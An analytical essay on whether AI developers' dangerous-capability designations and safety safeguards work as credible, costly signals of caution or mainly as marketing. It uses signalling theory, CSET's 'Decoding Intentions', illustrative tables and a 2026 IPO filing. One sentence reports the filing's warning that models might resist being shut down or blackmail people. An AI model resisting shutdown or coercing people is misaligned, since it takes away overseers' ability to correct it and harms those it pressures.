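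Restrictions have a weakness as a signal. A good signal is easier for an honest sender to give than for an impostor, as a marathon is easier for a healthy person to run. But a developer gives up more revenue by withholding a strong model than by withholding an ordinary one. In the table, a developer whose model would have brought in less than $60 million can still profit from withholding it. Someone else therefore has to show that the model is strong enough to sell before giving up sales is good evidence that the company takes a danger seriously.

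Outside testing has a different gap. Testers can expose a developer that falsely claims its model can break into a browser, but they can hardly expose one that claims only that it cannot rule a capability out, as the trial with 153 novices illustrated. The probability of exposure for precautionary designations therefore stays near zero however good the testers are, and the developer's credibility has to come from what it gives up.

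The numbers are also calculated as if there were only one announcement. *The Confidence Game* cites a 1985 model by Sobel in which a sender who expects to speak again may tell the truth more often to build credibility. Companies that release a new flagship model every few months are in that position, but a company preparing a share sale may care more about its audience this quarter than its audience next year.

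### CSET's costly signals

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's CSET, applied similar reasoning to AI. It defined costly signals slightly differently, as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. Each of the four mechanisms it listed has a counterpart in the designations. Publishing a safety framework ties a company's hands, because breaking a public promise is embarrassing. Security controls are largely a sunk cost, which the company pays at the start. Classifiers that run on every request resemble an installment cost, which the company keeps paying over time. Safeguards that the company can reuse for later models, or turn into a product for security teams, are reducible costs, because it can recover some of the money.

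By that classification, the published frameworks have been the weakest signal because companies can loosen their own commitments. Anthropic narrowed its security commitment eight days before launching Opus 4 and faced no visible consequences beyond some critical articles. The continuing costs of safeguards are harder to avoid while the safeguards stay on.

In its case study of private companies, "Decoding Intentions" contrasted OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, with Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. It treated the delay as a credible signal because Anthropic lost revenue by waiting, and it interpreted the motive as promoting responsible norms in the industry. Helen Toner, one of its writers, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so her praise for Anthropic, a competitor, did not come from loyalty.

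NDTV reported in February 2026 that Amodei had said on a podcast that Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, held it back to avoid setting off a race, and lost its lead in the market as a result. Anthropic probably did lose a great deal, though outsiders cannot know what that early version would have earned. It can now recover part of that loss, which was hard to recover in 2022, by telling the story to customers and recruits for free. But when it held the model back, it could not have been sure that anyone would ever hear about the decision.

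CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may count costs differently from governments. Both points apply to designations. OpenAI may see 20% more computing for monitoring as an ordinary engineering expense, while a regulator would see it as a sacrifice. OpenAI can also hardly have planned the cost of the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

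### How caution weakens the label

Even a sincere developer's designations can give the public little information if it also designates many safe models. Suppose that 30 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a careful developer designates 90% of the dangerous ones, or 27. If it also designates 30% of the 70 safe models, or 21, then 27 of the 48 designated models are dangerous, so a designated model has a 56% chance of being dangerous. If it designates 60% of the safe models, or 42, that chance falls to 39%, not much above the 30% that a reader would have assumed without any announcement.

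| Rule (invented figures) | Dangerous models designated, of 30 | Safe models designated, of 70 | Chance of danger if designated | Chance of danger if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for strong proof | 15 | 7 | 68% | 19% |
| Cautious | 27 | 21 | 56% | 6% |
| Cautious, with worse tests | 27 | 42 | 39% | 10% |

The first row has the most informative label and the worst safety record, because half of the dangerous models are released without extra protection. A developer can move from the second row to the third without being dishonest. If its tests stop distinguishing between models, as several biology tests have, it must designate more safe models to keep catching the same number of dangerous ones. This precaution makes its designations less informative.

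A developer that designated 60% of its safe models as dangerous to gain publicity would produce the same 39%. Readers who complain that the warnings have become routine are right that they can learn little from any one warning, but they cannot infer a motive from it. Companies could make the warnings more informative by saying how sure they are. OpenAI did so with Astra, first saying that it could not rule out Critical capability and later declaring it. Readers should have raised their estimate far more after the second announcement than after the first.

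### Profit and sincerity together

Both explanations can be true, since a company can be worried about its models and also profit from saying so. Anthropic's public filing for its share sale in October 2026 is an extreme case. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a 335-page document in which the company sought public investment while warning that its models might resist being shut down or blackmail people. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that an earlier draft devoted about 80 of its 261 main pages to risk, compared with 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

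The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are poor evidence that the company was either admitting danger or advertising capability. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later sue over something they were not told. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long risk sections are common. Anthropic's warnings go well beyond the usual, but legal caution and scientific concern would each have been a reason to include them.

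In the same filing, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and told investors that the returns on it were unclear, according to Business Standard, which carried the Reuters report. Anthropic also said that usage and revenue depend on new models arriving in a "continuous and overlapping cadence", so it loses money whenever it holds a model back. It also doesn't spend heavily on safety. Earlier in September, it estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July.

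Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety concerns, and their strategy treats commercial success as part of the precaution. If powerful AI is coming whatever they do, they would rather have careful developers at the front, and staying there takes money. Someone who believes this can want a launch to succeed for the sake of safety. An ambitious founder would also like this belief to be true. Self-interest can strongly influence a sincere belief, so a company can overstate a danger without intending to mislead.

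A company with thousands of employees may not have a single motive, so it may be more useful to ask whose judgement prevailed when caution and sales conflicted. Safety staff write the system card and decide how to describe the uncertainty, communications staff choose the order of the launch post, and the chief executive decides what to post himself. When Altman left the system card's caveat out of his post about GPT-5.3-Codex, a precautionary finding became an advertisement without anyone having changed their mind.

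### Observations that would favour each explanation

An observation helps distinguish the two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose a reader starts with even odds and thinks a mainly cautious developer would publicise an unflattering danger 60% of the time, and a mainly promotional one 15% of the time. Seeing such an announcement would then move the odds to four to one in favour of caution. Safeguards that both kinds of developer would have installed, perhaps to stop a rival stealing the model, do not change the odds. The table lists observations that would change them.

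| What to look at | Favours the marketing explanation | Favours the precautionary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers the developer publicises | Only those that reflect an ability customers want | Also those that make the product look unreliable |
| What happens to the uncertainty | It disappears in material for buyers and investors | It survives in the launch post and in executives' remarks |
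| What the designation costs | Reused safeguards, or a delay that a chip shortage explains | Sales the developer could have made, or safeguards customers never see |
| Who can check the claim | Nobody outside, for longer than security requires | Independent testers, with the right to publish |
| What happens when a promise becomes inconvenient | The developer rewrites the promise | The developer delays the product |
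| What it sells after a restricted release | The ability it warned about | Everything else, with that ability still restricted |
| What it does when the warnings stop making news | It stops issuing them | It keeps issuing them and paying for the safeguards |
| What it does if later tests find no danger | It keeps the label and drops the costs | It announces the finding and removes both |

Some rows are stronger evidence than others. Wording is easy to change, so a company that knows what its critics look for can keep its caveats in every post without becoming more cautious. Lost sales are harder to fake, though outsiders seldom know how large they were. The rows also overlap. A developer that lets in independent testers will usually find it harder to drop its caveats, so counting both at full strength would overstate the case.

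The companies' internal records from the weeks before a launch would be better evidence than any of these. Minutes showing that safety staff reached their verdict before anyone had drafted the announcement would support the precautionary explanation, and a message asking them to find a threshold for the announcement to mention would support the marketing explanation. So far the public has seen mostly what the companies chose to publish.
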